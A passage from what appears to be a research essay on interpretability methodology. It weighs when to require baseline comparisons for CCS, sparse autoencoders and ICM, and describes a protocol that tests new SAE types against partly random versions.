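The risk of dropping good methods comes mostly from using a comparison as a gate. A rule that only requires teams to report the comparison should have a much lower *q*, but it might also have a lower *h*, because people can ignore a number in a table. With h = 0.3, q = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, the saving is 10.8 − 2 − 2 = 6.8, slightly more than under the strict rule.

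Timing matters as well. This table gives a judgement of what different requirements would probably have done:

| Requirement | CCS | SAEs | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival baseline before publication | Nothing, since the paper included PCA | An early warning from small models | Bootstrapping would have cast doubt on the search |
| Rival baseline before scaling up | Little, since the method was already cheap | The best chance of saving effort | Some computing time saved |
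| Own test before a group joins | More people would have noticed PCA | Groups would have learned the strength of probes sooner | Groups would have found the reproduction problems themselves |
| Null baseline before publication | Random probes would have made some scores less impressive | Probing scores would have carried less weight | Random labels would have shown how easy the tasks were |

Requiring baselines at publication is easiest to enforce, because reviewers can ask for them, but a team can comply by using a weak one. For SAEs, it makes more sense to require them before scaling up, because the first papers needed only modest resources and the large investment came later, when companies trained collections of SAEs for much bigger models. Comparing SAEs with logistic regression before that investment would have added very little to the cost.

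Asking each group to run its own test helps because people tend to believe their own results. Lamsiyah and colleagues, for example, advise someone who wants to predict a known property to start with a well-tuned supervised probe and the same number of labels. They advise someone who wants to control a model's output to try simple directions in the activations before training a dictionary. They find SAEs more attractive when a researcher can reuse the same latents for many questions. But if ten groups each run a test that takes 2 units of resources, they use 20, which is more than the 18 that the test saves in the first calculation.

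A shared benchmark avoids much of this repetition, since one team builds the test and everyone else runs it. SAEBench has made it much easier to compare SAE designs, but it can also encourage people to compete on scores that mean little. Korznikov and colleagues used its probing and editing tests and found that partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on some of them. Smith and colleagues want future work to spend much less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practical tasks.

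Korznikov and colleagues propose a short protocol for anyone who introduces a new type of SAE:

1. Train the three partly random versions alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Score all of them on every metric that supports the claim of meaningful learning.
3. Repeat with several random seeds if possible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

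The extra training time is modest. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so the three extra versions take about 36 hours, or 108 with three seeds. The fourth step also avoids the main danger of a strict rule, which is ending the work over a single bad score. But the protocol checks only whether a metric can distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. An SAE could pass easily and still be a worse detector than logistic regression, so a team that recommends it for detection also needs to compare it with a well-tuned probe.
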